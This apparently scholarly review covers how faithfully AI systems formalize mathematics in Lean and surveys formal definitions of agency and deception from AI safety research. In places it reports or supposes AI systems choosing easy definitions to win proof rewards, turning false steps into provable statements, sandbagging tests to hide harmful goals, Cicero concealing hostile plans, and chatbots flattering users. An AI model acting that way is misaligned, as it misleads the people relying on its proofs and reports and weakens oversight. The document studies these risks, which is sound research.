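Definitions and theorems depend on what comes before them. In one linear algebra textbook, F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. In a benchmark curated by experts, the Lean version of one statement from the book covered only the complex numbers until other experts corrected it. If later results had relied on that version, the mistake would have spread to them.

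*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can find such mistakes. Four experts in Lean and mathematics compared 460 pairs of informal and formal statements phrase by phrase, using the surrounding text. After a second expert reviewed each comparison, 81.9% of the original links between phrases remained. The experts judged 296 of the formal statements (64%) unfaithful. Feng and colleagues assembled the pairs from several existing collections to test how well AI systems judge translations, so the 64% doesn't measure how often AI systems translate statements wrongly.

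GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight models at locating mistakes. It judged whether a statement was faithful with an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every mistake in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. Someone who repaired every mistake it found would often still have an unfaithful statement.

Feng and colleagues then removed the surrounding text from some pairs. In 85 cases, this left the informal statement with more than one reasonable reading, so it was impossible to say whether the formal statement was faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of those cases. It usually assumed one reading and gave a definite verdict, even though it almost always judged both readings correctly when the text specified which one was meant.

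### What "checked in Lean" assures

An AI system can prove a version of an open problem without settling the original question. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) records how Lean users reacted. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, explained that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, and its proof didn't appear to settle the harder one, from a 1996 paper. Bloom said the easier version was about as hard as a competition problem and speculated that Erdős had misstated it.

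Erdős did ask the question that Aristotle answered, so this was not purely a translation error. But checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed that the harder question remained open.

Xena's post on Lean proofs gives similar examples from the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. The post advises readers to check what the formal statement means and then compile the code themselves, and says nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers.

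Checking what a formal statement means can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the groups from which all finite groups are built. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The writer of one post about the proof had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions on the list. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

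That is less circular than it sounds, because if one definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a group that exists, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad might go unnoticed, because extra groups wouldn't make the list incomplete.

Proof checkers can also have bugs, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes additional checkers, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Running a proof through several checkers makes it less likely that a false theorem is accepted, but they could still accept a true theorem that misstates the intended claim.

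### The incentive to choose easy definitions

Suppose a company rewards an AI system for proving that the company's chatbot never deceives anyone, and lets the system choose the definitions. The system could define deception as requiring an intention, then use a formal model in which chatbots have no intentions. The theorem would follow immediately, and Lean would accept the proof. In general, rewarding proofs favours definitions that make them easy, whether or not the system aims to mislead people.

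Zhang and colleagues compared versions of their GPT-5.2 agent with and without Lean's error messages, and their results give some evidence of a similar effect. They instructed the agent to be faithful, but a run ended as soon as Lean accepted the statement.

| Version | Accepted by Lean | Also judged faithful by two models | Accepted by Lean but judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
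| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The error messages helped the agent produce many more faithful translations, but also many more unfaithful ones that passed. The agent only had to produce a well-formed statement, though, not prove it.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are biased towards provable statements when they translate mathematics into formal language. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model change each one to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If a false step became a provable statement, the translation had removed the error.

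In one case, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and correctly arrived at 45. Cornish and colleagues changed 45 to 51, making the step false. A system called Kimina treated x as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed trivially from an impossible assumption.

The four systems specialized for formalization often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training systems to produce correct Lean proofs. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it less, but they were also much larger, so the difference may not be due to training alone.

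People checked some of the altered steps in this experiment but did not judge the translations. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had made the step false, and people agreed with one of those models on 95.9% of a sample of 219 steps. The method can miss unfaithful translations, because a correct step can be translated into a different statement that is also true.

Neither study shows that rewarding a system for proofs causes it to change definitions. Showing this would require training otherwise identical systems with and without the reward. There is also some evidence against the more extreme worry that AI agents will exploit bugs in the checker to avoid doing a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

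Researchers can remove much of the incentive by settling the statement before a model tries to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) provides open problems as Lean statements with the proofs left blank, and the research group Epoch AI has models prove or refute conjectures stated in Lean. Reviewers can also look for loopholes. For *OpenFrontiers* (2026), which contains 200 such statements, one AI reviewer compared each statement with its source while another looked for easy ways to prove or refute it. Twenty-two statements needed repairs, after which the reviewers found only minor problems.

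Sometimes the same system writes the statement and the proof. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) reports that Axiom's prover received a description of an open conjecture in ordinary mathematical language, then stated and proved it in Lean. People could compare the Lean statement with that description, and they had chosen the problem because it was within reach of Mathlib. A system that proposed a theory of agency would also have to supply the main definitions.

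### Whether the rates carry over to philosophy

People can usually find mistakes in formalized mathematics because they largely agree on what the original means. No mathematician thinks the extreme value theorem covers the empty set, so the empty set shows the second version is wrong. Likewise, the misread timetable shows the crude definition of deception is wrong. But people disagree about whether the moth deceives the bird, so that example can't show whether a translation of "deception" is faithful.

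Like Feng and colleagues' ambiguous statements, deception can be formalized in more than one way, but no textbook shows which reading of deception is right. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that an AI system asked to formalize it might choose one reading without mentioning the others.

The rates of 19% and 27% are not a lower bound on how often machine-written definitions in philosophy would be unfaithful, even though philosophy is harder to formalize than textbook mathematics. The rates depend heavily on the system, and they may already be out of date, since few errors were found in the newest models' translations. They also depend on the material. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that conjectures about integer sequences carry a relatively low risk because they don't rely on long chains of definitions. A short philosophical argument might likewise avoid many of the technical traps in graduate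 algebra, such as Mathlib's inverse of zero.

The rates also measure only how often translations fail to match a given statement, whereas someone who formalizes deception must first decide what to state. Researchers could start with Carson's definition, measure how often AI systems mistranslate it into Lean, and compare that rate with the rates for textbooks. But even a perfect translation would keep any fault in Carson's definition.

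## Formal definitions of agency and how researchers received them

AI safety researchers have proposed several formal definitions of agency, partly because they want to know which systems pursue goals. People wrote all of them, but the reception of these definitions gives some idea of how the field would treat a definition written by an AI system.

Two of the most detailed formal definitions of agency build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.

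### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed that a system is an agent if one can describe its behaviour more briefly by assuming it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition could count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

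They explain their own test with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time if it chooses right, and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

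A causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism* for each of these three variables, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

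1. Put the cheese mostly on the left. The mouse starts choosing left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy.
2. Make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The mouse changes its policy again, so there is also an arrow from the ice to the policy.
3. Make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse is. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.
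4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It stops responding to where the cheese is, so it had been responding because its choice made a difference.

Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese to the policy *terminal*. It would remain if getting the cheese had no further effects, but would disappear if the mouse's choice had no effects. The procedure treats the variable at the end of a terminal arrow as a decision and the variable at its start as what the decision is for. It finds no agent in a system without terminal arrows.

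Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure can find the agents of game theory, but not that these are the only agents. Another assumption excludes agents that share a goal. If a robot and a person have exactly the same goal, the procedure counts them as one agent.

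The method exposed a problem in earlier work by Everitt and others. They had suggested making a content recommender safer by having it maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, and concluded that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But developers often build such models from data on how past users responded to recommendations, so a change in how recommendations affect people would change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. A diagram with mechanisms shows this link, which was missing from the original diagram. This is some evidence of fruitfulness, though one of the people who made the earlier claim also helped write the correction.

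### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of randomness. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. One calculates how goal-directed the mouse is as follows:

1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
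2. For each level of average utility that a mouse could achieve, take the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Find the policy among these that best predicts the actual mouse, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

The formula is

MEG = the maximum over π\* of the average of Σ [log π\*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)].

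Here π\* is one of the policies from step 2, *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is what it observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and the average is over its actual behavior.

The policy that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing scores log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

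MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG stays the same when the unit or zero point of the utility function changes, which matters because both are arbitrary. They also proved that MEG is always zero for a goal the system cannot affect. When the goal is unknown, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG.

They consider MEG an improvement on the earlier definition partly because it comes in degrees and doesn't require anyone to decide which variables are mechanisms. One can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version with them.

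### A thermostat under both definitions

Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and a thermostat signals a machine to heat or cool it. A working thermostat always sends the right signal. If the goal is a comfortable room, the thermostat's MEG is 0.69, the same as for the mouse that always goes towards the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict by imagining a heater altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat would keep sending the same signals, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished policy is fixed but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

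Reversing the machine in the first example doesn't lower the thermostat's MEG either. The thermostat now makes the room worse every time, but its score is still 0.69 because MEG counts reliably missing a goal the same as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that would make the score −0.69.

The verdicts differ because MEG depends on what a system does in its usual circumstances, while Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what it would do if those circumstances changed. Language models are a less clear case than thermostats. A model's weights are usually fixed after training, but if a user tells it that a tool now works in reverse, it may use the tool differently. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a model would seem to be an agent even when considered apart from its training process, at least for changes it can learn about from text.

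### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

A thermostat stuck on "cool" has an MEG of 0 if the goal is a comfortable room, but 0.69 if the goal is a colder one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They start from four conditions that philosophers have proposed for agency, and argue that each depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

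- An agent has a boundary. But when someone is holding a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of their surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. But whether a causal model contains such a source depends on which variables someone included. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out a decision and includes its effects, their procedure will label the effects as decisions.
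- An agent has a goal. But one can say that a broken thermostat has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to exclude the goals that are not meaningful.
- An agent adapts. But a fixed rule that responds to temperature counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, and as unchanging if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues argue for these claims philosophically and leave a formal proof for later. Jonathan Richens coauthored both this paper and *Discovering Agents*, so they are not entirely outside critics.

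Frame-dependence need not make agency arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured from the train or the ground, but physicists can convert one measurement into the other. Nobody has a rule for converting judgments of agency between frames. Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one could formalize Dennett's view as a preference for frames that predict or explain well.

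Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone used to describe it. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They say that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any other, so every mouse is equally directed towards cheese. But every such mouse has an MEG of 0, which is the right answer. They reply that 0 is also the highest score possible in that situation, but it is still a low score.

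A better objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same problem appears in MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments, which used a small simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When four squares counted as the goal, the best policy headed for the nearest ones. Its MEG was 18.9 for the actual goal but 35.4 for the best-fitting utility function that a search found, which rewarded only the nearer squares. The policy therefore scored higher for a narrower goal than for the one that had produced it.

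Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that other agents make the calculation much harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be found inside a system, which might avoid these problems. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion goes well beyond what they tested, because the two "goals" were just sorting two different sets of artificial data, and a better classifier might have succeeded.

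More recent evidence shows that some language models do encode something like a goal, at least for the step they are about to take. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied models writing code in several steps and found a goal-like encoding in a few attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. The researchers could redirect the model's next action by controlling what information these heads brought in. But this result doesn't address another of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, so what is inside the mouse may not fully determine what it is looking for.

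### Making the interpretation explicit

A defender of MEG can accept much of this criticism, because MEG is always relative to a stated utility function or set of variables. If two people disagree about whether the stuck thermostat is goal-directed, they can ask which goal each has in mind, and they will then agree that it scores 0 for comfort and 0.69 for cold. Someone who calls a system goal-directed without naming a goal has made a similar choice without stating it.

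MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. For example, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be any function of its own actions. They say that measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very insightful. They suggest treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that someone chose the wrong variables.

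Rajcic and Søgaard say they are "amenable" to the reply that such measures are useful tools even if they rest on rough assumptions. They ask researchers to state those assumptions prominently and use the measures only where appropriate. The remaining disagreement is therefore small, and mostly about whether to call the result objective.

However, stating the goal doesn't show that it is the right one. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, a mouse that always reaches it has the maximum MEG both for wanting cheese and for wanting yellow things. To find out which it wants, researchers have to put the cheese and the yellow things in different places.

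Other critics reject Dennett's starting point. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that a system has the agency needed for moral responsibility only if it has intentions of its own and treats its actions as commitments. On this view, language models have only the intentions we attribute to them, and adding randomness to their outputs doesn't give them a choice. Neither formal definition tries to capture this concept. The word "agency" may cover two concepts, one that matters for prediction and one that matters for blame, much as Carnap found two concepts of confirmation.

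### Who used the definitions

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, based their definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues'. Miehling and colleagues work at IBM, so the idea had spread beyond the group that proposed it. But they took the one-sentence version and left out the causal graphs. In their version, a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

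- It generates actions directed at some objective.
- It represents how actions lead to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relationship changes.

Each condition comes in degrees, whereas Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes or no. The second condition is also new, since the original test requires a system to respond to changes in what its actions do, but not to represent them in any particular way. Researchers who cite the same definition may therefore be using different concepts.

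*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends the causal approach to groups and cites Abel and colleagues' argument about frames. Foster (2026) instead starts afresh in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, summarizing his proposal as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". He defines an agent by four components: a goal, a memory, an interface with its environment, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do while the system is running. Foster calls this a conceptual decomposition, not a formal model, because it doesn't specify how the components work or what it takes to satisfy a goal. His survey of related work covers planning, robotics and earlier theories of agents, but neither of the causal definitions.

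This may have more to do with Foster's purpose than with any fault in those definitions. He wants computer scientists to develop ways to limit what agents spend, track whose authority they act on, and supervise them. An engineer can't work out how to set a system's budget from knowing that it would adapt if its actions had different effects.

Surveys have also omitted the causal definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list seven key definitions of AI agents from computer science, and neither causal definition is among them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, draws on a 1995 account by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. It defines an agent by a loop in which the system observes its environment, acts on it in pursuit of a goal, and adjusts to the results.

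Informal definitions have also been easier to apply to real products. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and use these dimensions to compare AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in the simulated grid. Calculating it requires the ability to run different policies in the system's environment, and they warn that the computation may be infeasible for large problems.

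A newer formal definition, which Everitt helped develop, has come closest to deployed systems. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes MEG for confusing goal-directedness with ability, and defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. Everitt and his coauthors estimated each model's abilities, calculated how well it would perform if it used them fully, and compared this with its actual performance. If a model can add reliably but guesses the total in a longer task, that counts against its goal-directedness, whereas being unable to add does not. They found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed, though they used test tasks rather than the work people give these models in practice.

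*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on behaviour alone. A system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, to serve those goals. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an analysis of what the model represents internally.

### Whether the definitions are converging

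The thermostat shows how far apart the proposals remain.

| Proposal | Verdict on a working thermostat |
|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its design process |
| MacDermott and colleagues | As goal-directed as possible towards a comfortable room |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame of reference |
| Miehling and colleagues | Lacks functional agency, because it cannot adapt |
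| Foster | Not an agent, if one applies his rule against fixed policies |

There is more agreement that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices made by whoever describes it. Kenton and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and both sets of critics accept some version of this. But these groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Everitt helped write three of the definitions discussed here, as well as a definition of deception built on causal models, and Richens worked on two of them and on Abel and colleagues' critique.

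Calculating MEG across changes to the environment like those in Kenton and colleagues' test could bring the two causal definitions closer together. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this but left it for future work. Suppose the thermostat's machine works normally half the time and in reverse the other half. The thermostat sends the same signals either way, so it makes the room comfortable only half the time, and its MEG for comfort falls to 0. A person who knew when the machine was reversed could choose correctly every time and would still score 0.69. Under both definitions, the thermostat alone would then not count as aiming at comfort. But this result would depend on which changes someone chose to include. If only the weather changed and the machine always worked normally, the thermostat would keep its score of 0.69.

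## Formal definitions of deception and how researchers received them

Logicians have been writing formal definitions of deception since at least 1998. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared their definitions with conditions that most philosophers accept. By these conditions, someone deceives another person about a claim if they

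- intend to deceive that person,
- do not believe the claim themselves,
- provide some evidence for it, and
- succeed, so that the person ends up believing it.

The deceiver doesn't need to say anything. An estate agent can deceive a customer by dressing like an experienced professional, but not if the customer's belief that the agent is experienced comes entirely from a friend's recommendation.

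Heidenreich found that only a few formal definitions fully met the philosophers' conditions. One that did was a 2010 definition of lying by Sakama and colleagues:

Cᵢⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp

That is, i tells j that p, i believes that p is false, and i intends j to believe p. The formula specifies how communication, belief and intention combine, but it does not define "believes" or "intends". Before applying it to a chatbot, someone would have to decide whether the chatbot believes anything.

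### Ward and colleagues' definition

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They defined belief and intention by how an agent behaves, using causal models like those in Kenton and colleagues' work on agency. In their definition, S deceives T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false, and
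3. S does not believe the proposition.

An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if the agent would be just as happy with the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed either way.

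*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which, but T doesn't. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one.

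S's best strategy is always to defend, and T's is to attack only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending, because T leaves it alone, but only 1 by retreating, because T attacks. T does well to leave a defending S alone, because a defending S is strong 90% of the time.

Now suppose that S is weak and defends:

1. T doesn't attack. It would have done the same if it had observed that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T believes that S is strong, which is false.
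2. If T was certain not to attack, a weak S would rather retreat and get 3 points. S is therefore defending to prevent an attack, so it intentionally causes T's decision.
3. S would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak. So S does not believe that it is strong.

All the conditions hold, and S deceives T.

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks whether a policy is deceptive, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. They could not have done this with an informal definition. They tried the program on a second game, in which T bets on a number that only S can see and S occasionally gains if T bets wrongly. Under an existing method that stops S from learning to influence T, S learned nothing, because influencing T is its only way to score. With the new check, S learned to report the number honestly. But both games are tiny, and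 the program works by testing every possible situation, which might be impossible in a realistic game.

### Whether acting as though something is true is the same as believing it

Ward and colleagues drew on Carson and another philosopher, James Mahon. On Mahon's account, as Sahbane and colleagues summarize it, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. The formal definition keeps most of this structure and handles some familiar cases well. Someone who misreads a timetable believes what they tell T, so they don't deceive T. The moth with bark-like wings doesn't choose its wings over an alternative, so it has no intention to deceive.

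The behavioural account of belief fits less well. By this account, S does not believe that it is weak in the game, even though it has observed that it is, because it would defend either way. Ward and colleagues would call its belief unidentifiable from its behaviour. That is a reasonable comment on the evidence, but in ordinary language a weak player who bluffs knows that they are weak.

Since S always defends, T learns nothing from seeing it defend and should still think there is a 10% chance that S is weak, which is correct. T counts as having a false belief only because it has to either attack or not. T would also have left S alone if it had seen nothing, so S's defence keeps T from learning the truth without giving it any new belief. Philosophers dispute whether this is enough for deception, according to Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008).

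A clearer counterexample is a firearms instructor who knows that a gun is unloaded but tells a student to treat every gun as loaded. The student handles it as though he had seen it loaded, and would relax if he saw that it was empty. By the behavioural definition, he therefore falsely believes that it is loaded. The instructor doesn't believe this, and she gave the rule to make him careful. So she deceives him according to the definition, although she has only told him openly to take a precaution.

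The condition about intention also differs from the philosophers' version, because it concerns T's *decision* and not T's belief. Suppose S wants T to leave a room and lets in some cold air. T wrongly concludes that the heating has broken and leaves, though he would have stayed if he had known it was working. S never meant T to think anything about the heating, so by Carson's definition there is no deception. But S intentionally caused T's decision, T's belief is false, and S doesn't share it, so the formal definition counts this as deception.

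Requiring S to intend the false belief itself would fix the cold room case. The firearms case needs a better account of belief, perhaps one that infers the student's probabilities from the bets he would accept, since he would not bet much on the gun being loaded. The two cases show that this definition includes things nobody would call deception. But both repairs would keep it behavioural, so the cases don't show that a behavioural definition must change the subject, as Strawson feared.

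### Definitions without intention

Many researchers would rather not attribute intentions to AI systems at all. A large survey of the field, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), adapts a definition from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if

- the receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so,
- that action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, and
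- the receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a model's written reasoning reveals a genuine intention. They prefer to ask what the model's signals cause.

The two definitions differ on the case of a seller who thinks a car's brakes are worn but tells the buyer they are fine. Unknown to the seller, a mechanic has just replaced them. The survey's definition counts this as deception because the buyer's belief differs from the seller's and leads to a sale, but Ward and colleagues' definition does not, because the buyer's belief is true. In ordinary language, the seller lied and tried to deceive the buyer, but failed. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow the receiver's belief to be true, though elsewhere they describe deception as causing false beliefs.

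Requiring intention also makes a difference when a company trains a chatbot to keep users coming back and it learns to praise every essay, including those it would rank as poor if asked to compare them. Users believe the praise and return. The survey's definition counts this as deception. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the chatbot would still praise poor essays if users were certain to return. If it would, because praise has become a habit, it isn't praising the essays to bring users back, so it doesn't deceive them.

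The survey's definition drops intention but still refers to the system's mind, because it depends on what the sender believes. Although the definition comes from research on animals, read literally it doesn't clearly cover the moth, which presumably has no beliefs about bark.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that also leaves out the speaker's beliefs. It is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it, divided by the number of things the speaker said. Suppose a house has no garage, and a seller's two hints raise a buyer's probability that it has one from 50% to 90%. The buyer's error grows by 0.4 over two hints, so the seller scores 0.2.

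This measure is close to the crude definition of deception as causing a false belief, yet it matched human judgment better than the alternatives. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues between language models. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with the new measure, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.74 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction and 0.67 for a language model's count of deceptive statements. The lead over the second-best measure is small for a sample of 60 dialogues. The experiment also did little to test the crude definition, because the seller's instructions listed the true features of the house, so the seller was unlikely to mislead a buyer through an honest mistake about them.

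The table applies the four definitions to the cases above.

| Case | Carson | Ward and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread timetable | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seller who is wrong about the brakes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot that praises out of habit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firearms instructor | No | Yes | No | No |

A big practical advantage of Abdulhai and colleagues' measure is that developers can train a model to score lower on it. In the house-selling task, training lowered a small Llama model's score to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The trained model was somewhat worse at the task itself, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53.

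### What experimenters did with the formal definition

Some researchers cite Ward and colleagues' definition and then choose another. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of strategic lying by language models, summarizes it in a sentence. The study then follows a broader definition by Peter Park and colleagues, arguing that some alternatives may anthropomorphize models by assuming they have beliefs. This overlooks the formal part of Ward and colleagues' work, which defines belief by behaviour to avoid that problem. The study's own initial definition also includes "knowingly false information", which is hard to identify without deciding what a model knows.

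Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also cite Ward and colleagues but leave intention out of their definition, because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. They borrow a definition from research on animals, under which a model's message is deceptive if it contradicts something the model has been told or trained on, and if a trusting reader who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions.

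*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychological definition of human deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the communicator considers false, and adds its own formulas for intention and behaviour. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games found no formal definition of deception in 39% of them.

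Starace and colleagues themselves rely heavily on Ward and colleagues' definition, though not to run experiments. They propose four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A project falls under the scheme only if its system meets Ward and colleagues' conditions. Starace and colleagues like the definition because one can test it by changing a system's inputs, and because it covers deception through true statements. This matters for their own research, in which a game character misled players mostly through selective framing and rarely through fabrication. (The players were also AI agents.)

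For Ward and colleagues, intention depends on which policies the agent would choose. Starace and colleagues also changed this definition, judging intention "at the design level" by asking whether causing an outcome is the reason for a system's architecture. They then classify Cicero, Meta's system for the negotiation game Diplomacy, as deceptive. Cicero discarded messages that would have revealed a hostile plan, but its designers had tried to make it honest and trained it on truthful messages.

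If intention depends on design, it seems strange to classify Cicero as deceptive, since it was designed to be honest. It qualifies only because the definition requires an intention to affect the other player's decision, and Cicero's designers certainly meant its messages to do that. The same condition makes letting in cold air a form of deception.

### Labelling examples without knowing what a model believes

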